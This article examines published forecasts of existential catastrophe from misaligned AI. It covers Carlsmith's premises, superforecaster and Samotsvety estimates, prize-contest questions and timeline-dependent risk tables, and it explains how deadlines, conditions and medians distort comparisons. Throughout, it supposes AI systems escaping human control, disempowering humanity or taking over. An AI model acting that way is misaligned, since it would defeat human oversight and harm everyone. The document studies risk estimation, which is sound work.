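Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them classed as AI experts, reviewed the argument on their own in September 2022. The questions were then posted on a shared platform, where the forecasters could challenge each other and change their answers, and other superforecasters added forecasts. A last round of updates followed in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023) published the results, including the individual reviewers' numbers, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

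| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Solo median, September 2022 | Group median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability given | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

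The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises of the argument. Their medians for timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty multiply to 42%, against Carlsmith's 21%. Their medians for the other three premises multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%, and most of that second difference comes from high-impact failures and disempowerment. They thought that people would probably be able to build these systems and would find them hard to align, but that serious harm, and above all a permanent loss of power, was much less likely to follow.

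The disagreement is larger if we assume that APS systems are feasible. Carlsmith's overall estimate is 5% and the superforecasters' is 1%, a difference of about five times. Dividing each by the probability they gave to APS systems becoming feasible yields 7.9% for Carlsmith and 1.25% for the superforecasters, a difference of more than six times. The superforecasters thought APS systems were more likely to become feasible than Carlsmith did, so the two differ more about how dangerous the systems would be than their overall estimates suggest.

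Carlsmith updated only somewhat towards the superforecasters, because the written reviews had mostly not persuaded him, the superforecasters' record on long-range questions was less proven, and he already knew that many thoughtful people put AI risk lower.

The superforecasters also estimated the probability of AGI itself, with May 2023 medians of 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming that AGI exists by 2070, they gave a median probability of 6% that, by 2200, humanity will have gone extinct or had its future potential drastically curtailed because of loss of control of AGI.

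### From 1% to 6%

If the medians were one person's beliefs, multiplying 6% by the 40% chance of AGI by 2070 would give a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and leads to a catastrophe by 2200. This reduces the sixfold gap to a factor of 2.4. Their total chance of catastrophe by 2200 could be higher, because AGI might arrive after 2070. If the 20% chance of arrival between 2070 and 2100 carried the same 6% risk, it would add 1.2 percentage points.

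The conversion can also start from the 1%. The last step in this table changes both the deadline and the definition of the catastrophe.

| What the figure assumes | Catastrophe by | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2070 | 1% |
| APS systems feasible by 2070 | 2070 | 1.25% |
| AGI exists by 2070 | 2070 | at most 2.5% |
| AGI exists by 2070 | 2200 | 6% |

The 2.5% again comes from the ceiling rule, here 1% divided by 40%. The rule applies if the 1% covers every catastrophe of the relevant kind by 2070.

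**The stricter definition of AI** can explain at most a rise from 1.25% to 2.5%. Suppose that any AGI would also be an APS system. The 80% chance that APS systems are feasible then includes the 40% chance of AGI, plus another 40% in which only weaker systems are available or nobody builds AGI. If the cases without AGI carry no risk, the risk given AGI is twice the overall 1.25%, and if they carry some, it is less than twice.

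Carlsmith accepts that the 80% and the 40% are compatible, but leaves open whether the two definitions differ enough to justify such a large gap. Part of the gap may arise because the timelines premise is about whether APS systems will be feasible, while the other question is about whether AGI will exist. The answers also depend on how AGI is defined and who is asked. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters in a Forecasting Research Institute study put the chance of AGI by 2070 at only 13%, with AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound economic transformation.

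**The later deadline** could account for the rest, provided that the danger lasts for decades. Suppose that AGI brings a 6% risk in all, spread evenly over the 50 years after it arrives, and that weaker AI brings none. The group's medians put 12% on AGI by 2043 and another 28% on the years from then to 2070. Take the middle of each period as the arrival date, starting from 2023. The early arrivals have 37 years before 2070, enough for a 4.4% risk, and the later ones have 13.5 years, enough for 1.6%:

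P(catastrophe by 2070) = 0.12 × 4.4% + 0.28 × 1.6% ≈ 1%

By 2200, any AGI that arrived by 2070 will have existed for more than 50 years, so the risk given AGI by 2070 is the full 6%. The 1%, the 40% and the 6% therefore all follow from the same set of beliefs.

However, the numbers fit less well if the 6% is spread over a period shorter than 50 years. If it were spread over five years, about 2.2 of the total 2.4 percentage points would fall before 2070. The extra 130 years therefore can't explain much of the gap for someone who thinks the danger lies mainly in the transition to AGI.

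**The wording of the outcome** might also be enough to explain the gap. The group's median for the catastrophe premise was 40%, so the typical forecaster thought a permanent loss of power by nearly all of humanity would probably not be an existential catastrophe. A forecaster with that view who gives 1% to an existential catastrophe by 2070 must give 2.5% to disempowerment. If they count every case of disempowerment as "future potential drastically curtailed", their risk by 2070 under the second question's wording would be 2.5%. If all of that risk came from AGI, dividing by 40% would give about 6%, with no added risk from the later deadline.

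Carlsmith's definition of an existential catastrophe seems close to a drastic curtailment of potential, so a forecaster who applied it consistently should have treated the two phrases alike. But the forecasters' solo answers to the catastrophe premise ranged from 0.1% to 100%, which suggests that they did not share an understanding of it. The second question is also broader in one respect, because it requires only loss of control of AGI and not the other steps in Carlsmith's argument.

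**The use of medians** may matter as much as any of this. The median of a group's totals need not equal the product of its medians, even if every member is consistent. Here are three invented forecasters who use one deadline and one definition of catastrophe throughout, and who see no risk without AGI:

| | AGI by 2070 | Catastrophe given AGI by 2070 | Catastrophe overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 10% | 6% | 0.6% |
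| Eli | 40% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Farah | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Median | 40% | 6% | 1% |

These are exactly the superforecasters' three medians. Every row multiplies correctly except the bottom one, which appears to be off by a factor of 2.4 because Eli's answer is the median in two columns and Dana's is the median in the third.

This problem occurs in Good Judgment's own results. The product of the six medians was about three times the median total in September 2022 and about a fifth of it in May 2023. The May medians would be incoherent as one person's beliefs, because the first five multiply to a 0.5% chance of disempowerment, while the overall figure for a catastrophe that requires disempowerment is 1%.

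The published numbers are not enough to work out how much of the gap each explanation accounts for. The definition of AI can account for at most a factor of two, but the deadline, the wording and the medians could each account for most or all of the rest. Individual forecasters' figures are available for Carlsmith's premises but not for the AGI questions, so readers can't check whether any one forecaster's answers are consistent. Asking the same people for the chance of catastrophe by 2070 given AGI by 2070, in the wording of the 6% question, would have isolated the effect of the deadline.

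### Does multiplying premises make the total too low?

The forecasters also answered different kinds of question, giving the 1% after working through six premises and the 6% in answer to a single question. Some critics think the first method makes overall estimates too low.

In an August 2015 article, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, and gave him a 2% chance. Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His main complaint, which Kaufman (2016) quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, is that a forecaster considering a later stage has to assume that all the earlier ones have happened, and update on what that would reveal. A Trump who had survived the early stages was a stronger candidate than Silver was picturing in August.

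The same applies to Carlsmith's disempowerment premise. To judge it, a forecaster has to picture a world in which AI has proved hard to align, companies have deployed it anyway, and it has done more than $1 trillion of damage despite any warnings along the way. Someone who pictures today's AI and institutions instead will probably answer too low.

Reluctance to give high probabilities can cause the same problem. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that in late March 2016 prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the nomination. That corresponds to roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and, if he did, a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Both figures might have sounded overconfident. A forecaster who refuses to give probabilities that high can push any overall probability towards zero by adding stages.

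In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, worries that Carlsmith's 5% mostly reflects the format of the estimate, which multiplies the probabilities of successive steps. He points out that a forecaster who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will stay near 50% at each step. Six such steps give 1 in 64, or about 1.5%, and three give 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two.

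Carlsmith had anticipated the objection, and *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* includes a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. This is a weak test, because Carlsmith was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and tried to keep the numbers consistent. Soares's own quick estimates differed modestly in the expected direction, at 77% with three premises and 69% with six, though Soares thought both were too low.

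Carlsmith also restated the argument in terms of survival, which gives about a 95% chance. Soares replies that this doesn't help, because humanity survives in that version if any one of the premises fails, so a hesitant forecaster will get a high chance of survival. He suggests instead listing things that survival requires. For illustration, a 50% chance of at least 20 years to prepare, a 75% chance that alignment is fairly easy and a 60% chance of a competent research culture would together give a 22.5% chance of survival.

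Carlsmith points out a weakness in this argument too, in a reply to Soares. People might survive even if not all three hold, so the 22.5% depends on each one being necessary. Carlsmith thinks that some arguments really do have many independent steps, and that the skill is in working out how many. Being struck by lightning during a shark attack, shortly after winning the lottery, should for example get a tiny probability. For AI, Carlsmith thinks it is reasonable to separate at least whether the technology arrives, whether alignment is hard and whether people fail to cope. Carlsmith also doubts that scenarios outside the six premises make up anywhere near half of the risk from power-seeking AI.

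Carlsmith seems right about the method, since multiplication is valid if the conditional probabilities are good. It is harder to establish that they are good, and the superforecasters' answers are a weaker test of this than one would hope. Good Judgment asked them whether their product differed from the total they would have given directly. But of the 18 who gave a single number as their solo overall figure, 13 gave about the product of their own premises. If they simply multiplied, their totals aren't an independent check.

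A few people gave an overall probability that differed from the product of their probabilities for the premises. One AI expert's probabilities multiply to about 0.4%, but the expert's overall figure was 15%. Another AI expert's multiply to less than 0.01%, but the overall figure was 5%. A non-expert's overall figure was lower than the product, at 12% compared with 16%. The two experts may have noticed that their probabilities for the premises were too low, or they may have included catastrophes in which one of the premises is false.

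The bias, if there is one, would make the 1% too low but affect the 6% less, so it could help explain the gap. It explains little of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith. In the three-premise version, assuming the timelines premise leaves Soares at 90% and Carlsmith at 7%. Those estimates are still 13 times apart, compared with about 17 times for their overall figures. To attribute the difference to format, one would have to believe that two or three multiplications had hidden a risk of that size.

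### Headlines of "1%" and "6%"

The summary "Superforecasters put AI doom at 1%" would leave out the 2070 deadline, so readers could take 1% as the chance that AI ever causes a catastrophe. But the same group gave at least a 60% chance that AGI would not exist by 2070, and thought AGI would carry a risk long afterwards. A reader who is certain that AGI will exist by 2070 but otherwise defers to the group would put the risk by 2200 at 6%.

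The headline "Superforecasters put AI doom at 6%" would omit the 2200 deadline and the assumption that AGI exists in 2070. The group's overall figure for 2200 could be as low as 2.4% if there is no danger in worlds without AGI in 2070. It reaches 6% only if those worlds are just as dangerous, and nobody asked the group about them. The headline would also make the group look slightly more worried than Carlsmith, whose original estimate was 5%, but given feasible APS systems and a 2070 deadline, the superforecasters' estimate was less than a sixth of Carlsmith's.

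Both headlines would also need the date, May 2023. According to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, superforecasters on a later panel came to expect a larger impact from AI than they had when the panel began. If the Good Judgment group now gave AGI by 2070 an 80% chance and thought it as dangerous as before, AGI by 2070 would contribute 4.8 percentage points to the risk by 2200 instead of 2.4, but the conditional figure would still be 6%.

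## The Future Fund's question conditional on AGI by 2070

Good Judgment's forecasters gave 6% as their answer to a question from a prize competition, although the original question had no 2200 deadline. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund, announced the competition in September 2022. It offered up to $1.5 million for published work that changed its views about AI. Those views affected how it would allocate hundreds of millions of dollars.

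To show what would count as a change, Nick Beckstead of the Future Fund gave a probability for each of three propositions. An entry that moved one of these probabilities to a threshold would win $500,000.

| Proposition | Beckstead's probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, given AGI by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
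| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

The first proposition is that if developers build AGI by 2070, humanity will lose control of it and consequently die out or "drastically curtail its future potential". Beckstead described the probabilities as fair betting odds rather than results from a detailed model. They were personal views, not necessarily those of the whole team. After FTX collapsed, Beckstead wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes.

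### No deadline for the catastrophe

Beckstead's 15% is conditional on AGI arriving by 2070, but it has no time horizon for the catastrophe. If AGI arrived in 2065 and people lost control of it in 2150, that would still count.

How much the missing deadline matters depends on how long a forecaster expects the danger to last. After a forecasting tournament in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants for the chance of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200, given AGI by 2070. Rose Hadshar and the institute report that the superforecasters' median rose from 1% to 3% with the later deadline, while the AI experts' rose only from 6% to 7%. Leaving out the deadline could therefore change the superforecasters' answers a lot but have little effect on the experts'.

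The condition also covers a range of arrival dates. One commenter on the announcement would have preferred "AGI in 2070", because the answer to "AGI by 2070" depends partly on when the forecaster expects AGI. If the risk varies with the arrival year, two forecasters who agree on the risk for each year can still give different answers.

Under Beckstead's definition, AGI has arrived when AI transforms the world as profoundly as programs that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. An AI that causes human extinction also counts, even if it never transformed the economy first. When a commenter asked about an engineered virus, Beckstead replied that it would not count if a person had used AI to make it, but probably would if the AI had formed the intention itself and released the virus without human direction.

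If people lose control of an AI system and it destroys humanity, that system would almost certainly qualify as AGI. The risk in a world without AGI, which complicates many other conversions, is therefore close to zero here by definition.

### From 15% to about 6%

Beckstead gave no probability for AGI by 2070, but it must lie between the 20% for 2043 and the 60% for 2100. With a 15% risk conditional on AGI by 2070, that scenario contributes between 3 percentage points (0.15 × 0.20) and 9 percentage points (0.15 × 0.60) to Beckstead's unconditional risk.

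Details in the announcement narrow this range. Beckstead described the probability distribution for AGI's arrival as roughly a trapezium, about twice as high in 2022 as in 2100, followed by a long tail. If the probability of arrival by 2100 is 60%, the probability by 2043 is about 20%, as in the table, and the probability by 2070 is about 41%. The contribution is then 0.15 × 0.41, or about 6%.

The 15% covers only AGI that arrives by 2070. If later AGI were just as dangerous, the 19% chance that it arrives between 2070 and 2100 would add almost 3 percentage points to the total risk, bringing it to 9%. AGI that arrives after 2100 would add more.

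Hadshar and the institute make almost the same conversion. They assume that the chance of AGI rises in a straight line between 2043 and 2100, which gives a 39% chance by 2070 and a contribution of 5.8%. Their table lists the 5.8% as the Future Fund's figure for "2070", beside Carlsmith's 5%, which counts only catastrophes by 2070. But the 5.8% is the chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and leads to a catastrophe at any time. If a third of that risk fell after 2070, the fund's figure for 2070 would be 3.9%, which is lower than Carlsmith's.

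Another commenter on the announcement converted in the opposite direction, dividing Carlsmith's revised total of over 10% by his earlier 65% for the timelines premise. This gave over 15%, about the same as Beckstead's 15%. But the 65% was for feasible APS systems rather than AGI, and Carlsmith may have changed it by the time he revised the total. His total also leaves out catastrophes after 2070, which Beckstead's estimate includes. Carlsmith's answer to the fund's question could therefore have been well above 15%.

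Asking about danger and arrival separately lets a funder see which estimate an argument changes. An argument that AGI is unlikely this century could halve the unconditional risk without affecting the 15% risk given AGI, while an argument that alignment is easy could lower the 15% without changing the chance of AGI. When Hadshar and the institute set all three probabilities at their lower thresholds, the contribution falls from 5.8% to 1.4%, because the risk given AGI and the chance of AGI both fall by about half.

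### Open Philanthropy's version

Open Philanthropy announced a successor contest in March 2023, with $225,000 in prizes. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) kept the condition of AGI by 2070 and asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe "due to loss of control over an AGI system". They defined AGI as, roughly, AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at human cost or less. They did not include Beckstead's rule that an AI-caused catastrophe automatically counts as AGI.

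The Future Fund also set no date for the catastrophe. An entrant, Mitchell Reynolds, asked what period "will suffer" was meant to cover and planned to assume it ran to the end of this century. Reynolds doubted the judges wanted to hear about AGI that people deploy by 2070 and lose control of in 2500. Another entrant could reasonably have included such cases, and the two essays would then have answered different questions.

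The judges' own answers ranged from about 5% to about 50%, and their probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Schukraft and Favaloro do not pair the two sets of numbers, so the judges' unconditional estimates are unknown. If the judge who answered 50% also gave AGI by 2043 a 45% chance, AGI by 2070 would contribute at least 22.5 percentage points to that judge's overall risk estimate. If the same judge gave AGI by 2043 a 10% chance, the minimum would be 5 percentage points.

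### Samotsvety's 25% and 38%

Samotsvety is a forecasting group that chose most of its members for their records on public forecasting platforms. The FTX Foundation asked the group about AGI and the risk it would bring, and two questions about AI takeover and transformative AI were added at a reader's request. Eleven members answered in September 2022. Samotsvety also gives separate results for the five who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined. Concern about AI risk is common in that movement.

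| Question | All eleven | Subgroup of five | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

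The newsletter Future Matters first compared the 25% directly with the 38% and concluded that takeover made up about two thirds of the group's AI risk. Eli Lifland, who had compiled the forecasts, pointed out that only the 38% is conditional on AGI. Dividing 25% by the 81% chance of transformative AI gives 31%, about four fifths of 38%, and the editors corrected the share accordingly.

The corrected comparison is much better, but it attributes the whole remaining gap between 31% and 38% to catastrophes other than takeover. Those catastrophes probably explain some of it. According to a footnote to the forecasts, the 38% includes any existential catastrophe that AI causes, and Lifland considered the additional risk small but not negligible. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in Open Philanthropy's contest, estimates that, given AGI by 2070, the risk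 is 6% from loss of control and 12% from all AGI-related catastrophes. Including the other catastrophes doubles that estimate, while Samotsvety's gap requires an increase of less than a quarter.

The 25% estimate also covers only takeovers by 2100, so transformative AI that arrives in 2095 would have five years to take over. The 38% estimate has no deadline, and even by 2100, AGI that arrives by 2070 would have had at least 30 years.

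The clause "barring an earlier catastrophe" does little to explain the gap, because its effect mostly cancels out. The first two questions exclude worlds in which a disaster strikes before the AI in question arrives, and the other three do not. If the chance of such a disaster were 10%, including those worlds would lower the 25% to 22.5% and the 81% to 73%, and the ratio would still be 31%. Dividing the 25% by the group's 73% for AGI by 2100 would be a mistake, because only the 25% excludes earlier disasters. The result, 34%, would appear to close almost half of the gap only because of that mismatch.

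The cancellation is imperfect because the takeover question rules out catastrophes before APS systems, while the other question rules out catastrophes before transformative AI. If APS systems came first and took over, the 25% would include a takeover in a world that never reached transformative AI. The risk given transformative AI would then be below 31%, and the gap would be wider.

Lifland's method of combining the forecasts could also produce a gap. For each question, he dropped the highest and lowest answers, converted the rest to odds and took their geometric mean. As with the superforecasters' medians, dividing one combined forecast by another doesn't necessarily give the group's combined conditional forecast.

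Suppose there are only two forecasters, Gita and Hugo, and both put the risk of takeover given transformative AI at 38%. Gita gives transformative AI a 45% chance and Hugo gives it 96%.

| | Transformative AI | Takeover given transformative AI | Takeover overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 45% | 38% | 17.1% |
| Hugo | 96% | 38% | 36.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 82% | 38% | 26% |

Dividing the combined 26% by the combined 82% gives 31%, although Gita and Hugo both said 38%. Aggregation alone could explain the whole gap, but only if forecasters disagree widely about the chance of transformative AI. If Gita's chance were 70% and Hugo's 88%, the division would give 37%. In the comments on *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, Lifland wrote that some questions had one or two outliers at each end but the other answers were fairly close together, which suggests a smaller effect than in the example.

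The subgroup's answers show a similar gap. Dividing its 14% by its 86% gives 16%, compared with 23% given AGI by 2070. The subgroup thinks transformative AI is slightly more likely than the full group does, so doubts about whether the technology will arrive cannot explain its lower takeover estimate.

Lifland's figures avoid the aggregation problem because they come from one person. He gave a 35% chance of takeover and an 80% chance of transformative AI, both by 2100. Together, these imply at most a 44% chance of takeover given transformative AI, if he allowed for earlier catastrophes in the same way in both estimates. He also wrote that further thought could change his 35% to anything from 10% to 90%, a range far wider than the gap between 31% and 38%.

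### Samotsvety beside the Future Fund

Samotsvety and Beckstead both estimated the risk conditional on AGI by 2070, so the same conversion works for both. Neither estimated the probability of AGI by 2070, but both estimated it for the early 2040s and for 2100. The figures below use a 2070 probability interpolated linearly between those estimates.

| | Catastrophe given AGI by 2070 | AGI by 2070 | Contribution to overall risk |
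|---|---|---|---|
| Beckstead | 15% | 39% | 5.8% |
| Samotsvety, all eleven | 38% | 52% | 20% |
| Samotsvety, subgroup of five | 23% | 50% | 12% |

Given AGI by 2070, Samotsvety's estimate is about two and a half times Beckstead's. Without the condition, it is more than three times as high, because the group also thinks AGI by 2070 is more likely than Beckstead does. Some of the difference arises because Beckstead counted only loss of control, while the group counted every existential catastrophe from AI. If four fifths of the group's 38% came from takeover, its comparable figure would be about 30%, still twice Beckstead's.

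### Four answers from one model

*AI X-Risk: Integrating on the Shoulders of Giants* (2022), an entry in the Future Fund's competition, lets readers change the deadline and the condition while keeping the same forecaster. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each proposition depends on the propositions that feed into it. In this model, a catastrophe happens only if AGI exists, has misaligned goals, can escape human control and has enough power to do the damage.

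The result for 2070 can be roughly reproduced by hand from the central inputs:

- **42%:** AGI is affordable and someone has a workable design (65% for each).
- **20%:** the systems that society relies on are vulnerable enough for an AI to cause an existential catastrophe.
- **47%:** the design has misaligned goals and can escape control.
- **40%:** people build the AGI and the catastrophe follows, allowing for the chance that they notice the danger and lose interest in building it.

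The product is about 1.6%. The entry's simulation, which draws 10,000 sets of inputs for each year from ranges around the central values, gives 1.68%. It also gives the chance of AGI and the risk if AGI exists:

| | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | 31.55% | 58.12% |
| Catastrophe | 1.68% | 6.53% |
| Catastrophe, given AGI by the same date | 5.32% | 11.22% |

The same assumptions thus give four estimates of the risk, the highest almost seven times the lowest. Conditioning on AGI more than triples the 2070 figure, from 1.68% to 5.32%, but less than doubles the 2100 figure, from 6.53% to 11.22%, because in the model, AGI by 2100 is already more likely than not.

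The 11.22% in the bottom row appears to be the risk by 2100 given AGI by 2100, although the entry's summary attaches the condition "by 2070" to both figures in that row. Dividing 1.68% by 5.32% gives 32%, the model's chance of AGI by 2070, but dividing 6.53% by 11.22% gives 58%, its chance of AGI by 2100. The simulation treats each year separately, and the run for 2100 assumes only that AGI exists by then.

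The risk given AGI doubles between the two dates because the model assumes that trends up to 2070 continue, so that by 2100 society is more vulnerable and AI is harder for its users to understand. The model does not follow an AGI from 2060 onwards and give it more time to go wrong. According to a footnote, it doesn't account for the order of events between the building of AGI and the catastrophe.

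The model therefore cannot tell us how much of the 6.53% comes from AGI that arrives after 2070. The answer depends on how much risk AGI that arrived earlier still poses after that year:

| Assumption about AGI that arrives by 2070 | Its contribution by 2100 | Contribution of later AGI | Later AGI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| It causes no catastrophe after 2070 | 1.68% | 4.85% | 74% |
| It is as dangerous by 2100 as later AGI | 3.54% | 2.99% | 46% |
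| It accounts for all the risk | 6.53% | 0% | 0% |

The top row requires an 18% risk from AGI that arrives between 2070 and 2100, even though this later AGI has less time to cause a catastrophe before the deadline. The bottom row requires a 21% risk from earlier AGI and none from later AGI. Values near the middle row seem more plausible, but that judgment doesn't come from the model.

The inputs are uncertain too. The entry reports standard deviations of 3.42 percentage points for the 5.32% estimate and 6.86 for the 11.22% estimate. Its author is an expert in modelling rather than AI, and describes several of the probabilities about incentives as placeholders for others to improve. The numbers are more useful as an illustration of how deadlines and conditions interact than as a forecast.

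None of the four risk figures answers the Future Fund's question, which asked about the risk of a catastrophe at any time, given AGI by 2070. The closest is 5.32%, which leaves out catastrophes after 2070. That figure is below the fund's 7% threshold, but the answer would be above 7% if AGI that arrived by 2070 added even 0.6 percentage points to the overall risk after that year. A judge who accepted every number in the model would still have had to choose a deadline for the catastrophe before deciding whether the entry had crossed the threshold.

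## Forecasts that depend on when powerful AI arrives

A probability of catastrophe "given AGI by 2070" lumps together AGI in 2028 and AGI in 2068, which may not be equally dangerous. Eli Lifland, who compiled Samotsvety's forecasts, knew of no survey that had asked how the risk changes with the arrival date. In September 2022, posting as elifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, he put that question to other forecasters and gave his own figures for five periods:

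| AGI arrives | Chance | Existential catastrophe, given that arrival | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1% |
| Total | 100% | | 50.45% |

This calculation uses the arrival-date formula with periods instead of years. Lifland started from an overall guess of about 50% and filled in the rows afterwards, so the total shows only that the rows are consistent with that guess.

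AGI before 2040 contributes 20.85 of the 50 percentage points. This is the chance that AGI arrives before 2040 and eventually causes a catastrophe, which is higher than the chance of a catastrophe before 2040.

The chances add up to 100%, so the last row has to include the possibility that nobody ever builds AGI. A 45% risk makes little sense in that case. If 10 of the 38 percentage points were for "never", and weaker AI posed no risk, the total risk would fall to about 46%.

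Lifland gave a 35% chance of AI takeover by 2100 at about the same time as his 50% estimate, and most of the gap between the two comes from the deadline. He also gave transformative AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100. If transformative AI and AGI are treated as the same thing, 20 of the 38 points in the last row fall after 2100 and account for 9 points of risk. That leaves about 41 points from AGI that arrives by 2100. The remaining gap of about six points could come from catastrophes that don't involve a takeover, or from takeovers after 2100 by AGI built earlier.

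One reader asked which definition of AGI Lifland was using, but the thread contains no answer. A looser definition could change both columns, so two people who expect the same future could fill in the table differently.

### Is early AGI more dangerous?

Lifland divided his 50% chance of success into three parts and asked how extra time would affect each:

- **Alignment turns out fairly easy (10%).** The arrival date hardly matters, though a very early one might hurt a little.
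- **Researchers solve it through hard technical work, probably with help from weaker AIs (20%).** More time probably helps, both for the research and for training more people to do it.
- **Researchers solve it with strong help from governments or coordination between developers (20%).** Lifland was unsure whether delay helps here, but guessed that it does slightly, because a longer wait probably brings more warning signs.

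He concluded that timing matters "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount", so his risk estimate falls by only 5 points from each period to the next.

A much steeper decline is also defensible. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, put the risk at 50% if superintelligence had arrived in 2022 and guessed that each further year of alignment research would remove about one percentage point. At that rate, alignment would take about 50 years to solve. More researchers and work on systems that resemble the eventual superintelligence would speed up the decline, while diminishing returns would slow it down. McAleese assumed that these effects roughly cancel out, making the decline linear, and called the estimates very uncertain.

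There are also reasons to think a later AGI could be more dangerous. One is a hardware overhang, in which computing power accumulates before anyone knows how to build AGI. Whoever then finds the method can immediately run it on an enormous scale, which leaves researchers little time with systems that are strong enough to learn from but too weak to do lasting harm. Lifland, arguing against his own view, makes the related point that a longer wait might mean less time with strong systems. He also worries that the developers who lead a later race might not care about alignment at all, which would make coordination harder. McAleese adds that a war could raise the risk from AI.

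Another argument for an early arrival is that it could lower the total risk to humanity. An aligned superintelligence could protect people from engineered pandemics and other dangers, and they remain exposed every year without one. In McAleese's model, delay is worthwhile only if those other dangers add less than about one percentage point of risk a year. Natural existential risk is far lower than that, at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 percentage points a year, according to McAleese, who cites Toby Ord's estimates. The argument therefore depends on dangers that people create. Even if it is right, it doesn't show that early AGI is any safer, so it gives no reason to change Lifland's risk column.

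The overhang argument is relevant to that column, and its strength depends on whether a lack of computing power or a lack of ideas is delaying AGI. If developers already use all the computing power they can get, little of it can pile up unused.

### Moving the arrival dates forward

Suppose a forecaster keeps Lifland's risk estimates for each period but expects AGI much sooner. The arrival chances below are invented for illustration and leave out the period before 2025 because it has passed.

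| AGI arrives | Chance in 2022 | Invented chance | Risk, given that arrival | New product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 35% | 55% | 19.25% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 10% | 45% | 4.5% |
| Total | | 100% | | 55.25% |

The total rises by only about 5 points, from 50% to 55%, but the part that comes from AGI arriving before 2040 more than doubles, from 21 points to 43. If this forecaster gave only a single p(doom) before and after the change, readers would see a small increase and could easily miss that most of the risk now comes from AGI arriving before 2040.

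The total barely changes because Lifland's risk is similar in every period, but it would change much more with McAleese's straight line. The next table applies both sets of arrival probabilities to three views of how the risk depends on the arrival date. For McAleese's line, it uses the midpoint of each period as the arrival date, equates AGI with superintelligence, and sets the risk after 2060 to zero. The last row reverses Lifland's percentages, so the risk rises from 45% for the earliest AGI to 65% for the latest.

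| View of the danger | Total, 2022 chances | Total, invented chances | From AGI before 2040, 2022 chances | From AGI before 2040, invented chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland: falls slowly | 50% | 55% | 21 points | 43 points |
| McAleese: falls by a point a year | 20% | 34% | 14 points | 31 points |
| Lifland's percentages reversed | 60% | 55% | 20 points | 39 points |

Earlier dates raise the total a little, raise it a lot or lower it, depending on which of the three views is used. But the contribution from AGI before 2040 roughly doubles in every row, because the chance of AGI arriving by then rises from 37% to 75%. People can therefore decide how urgently to act without settling whether late AGI is safer than early AGI, though they would need to settle that to decide whether to delay AI.

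Forecasters may not be able to change one column without changing the other. For example, evidence that fairly simple methods are enough for AGI would bring the expected arrival date forward, but it might also change estimates of how hard the resulting systems are to align. The 60% for 2025–2030 was Lifland's 2022 estimate for a world in which AGI came surprisingly soon. By 2026 he knew much more about what such a world would look like.

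### Lifland's views in 2026

Lifland now works at the AI Futures Project, where he helped write AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027. The group forecasts an earlier milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), Lifland moved his median for that milestone from early 2032 to mid-2030 in April 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a similar shift for his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

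Lifland's mid-2030 median is for the Automated Coder, which is not AGI. His 2022 table implies a median of about 2050 for AGI, if the probability of its arrival is spread evenly within each period. Unless he expects AI to take well over a decade to get from automated coding to AGI, he now expects AGI much sooner than he did in 2022.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its forecast timelines had become slightly shorter. Lifland expects automated coding to arrive later than the group's model predicts, to allow for unknown flaws in the model and shortages of training data. But he expects progress after that to be faster than the model predicts, partly because AI will also speed up the design and production of computer hardware.

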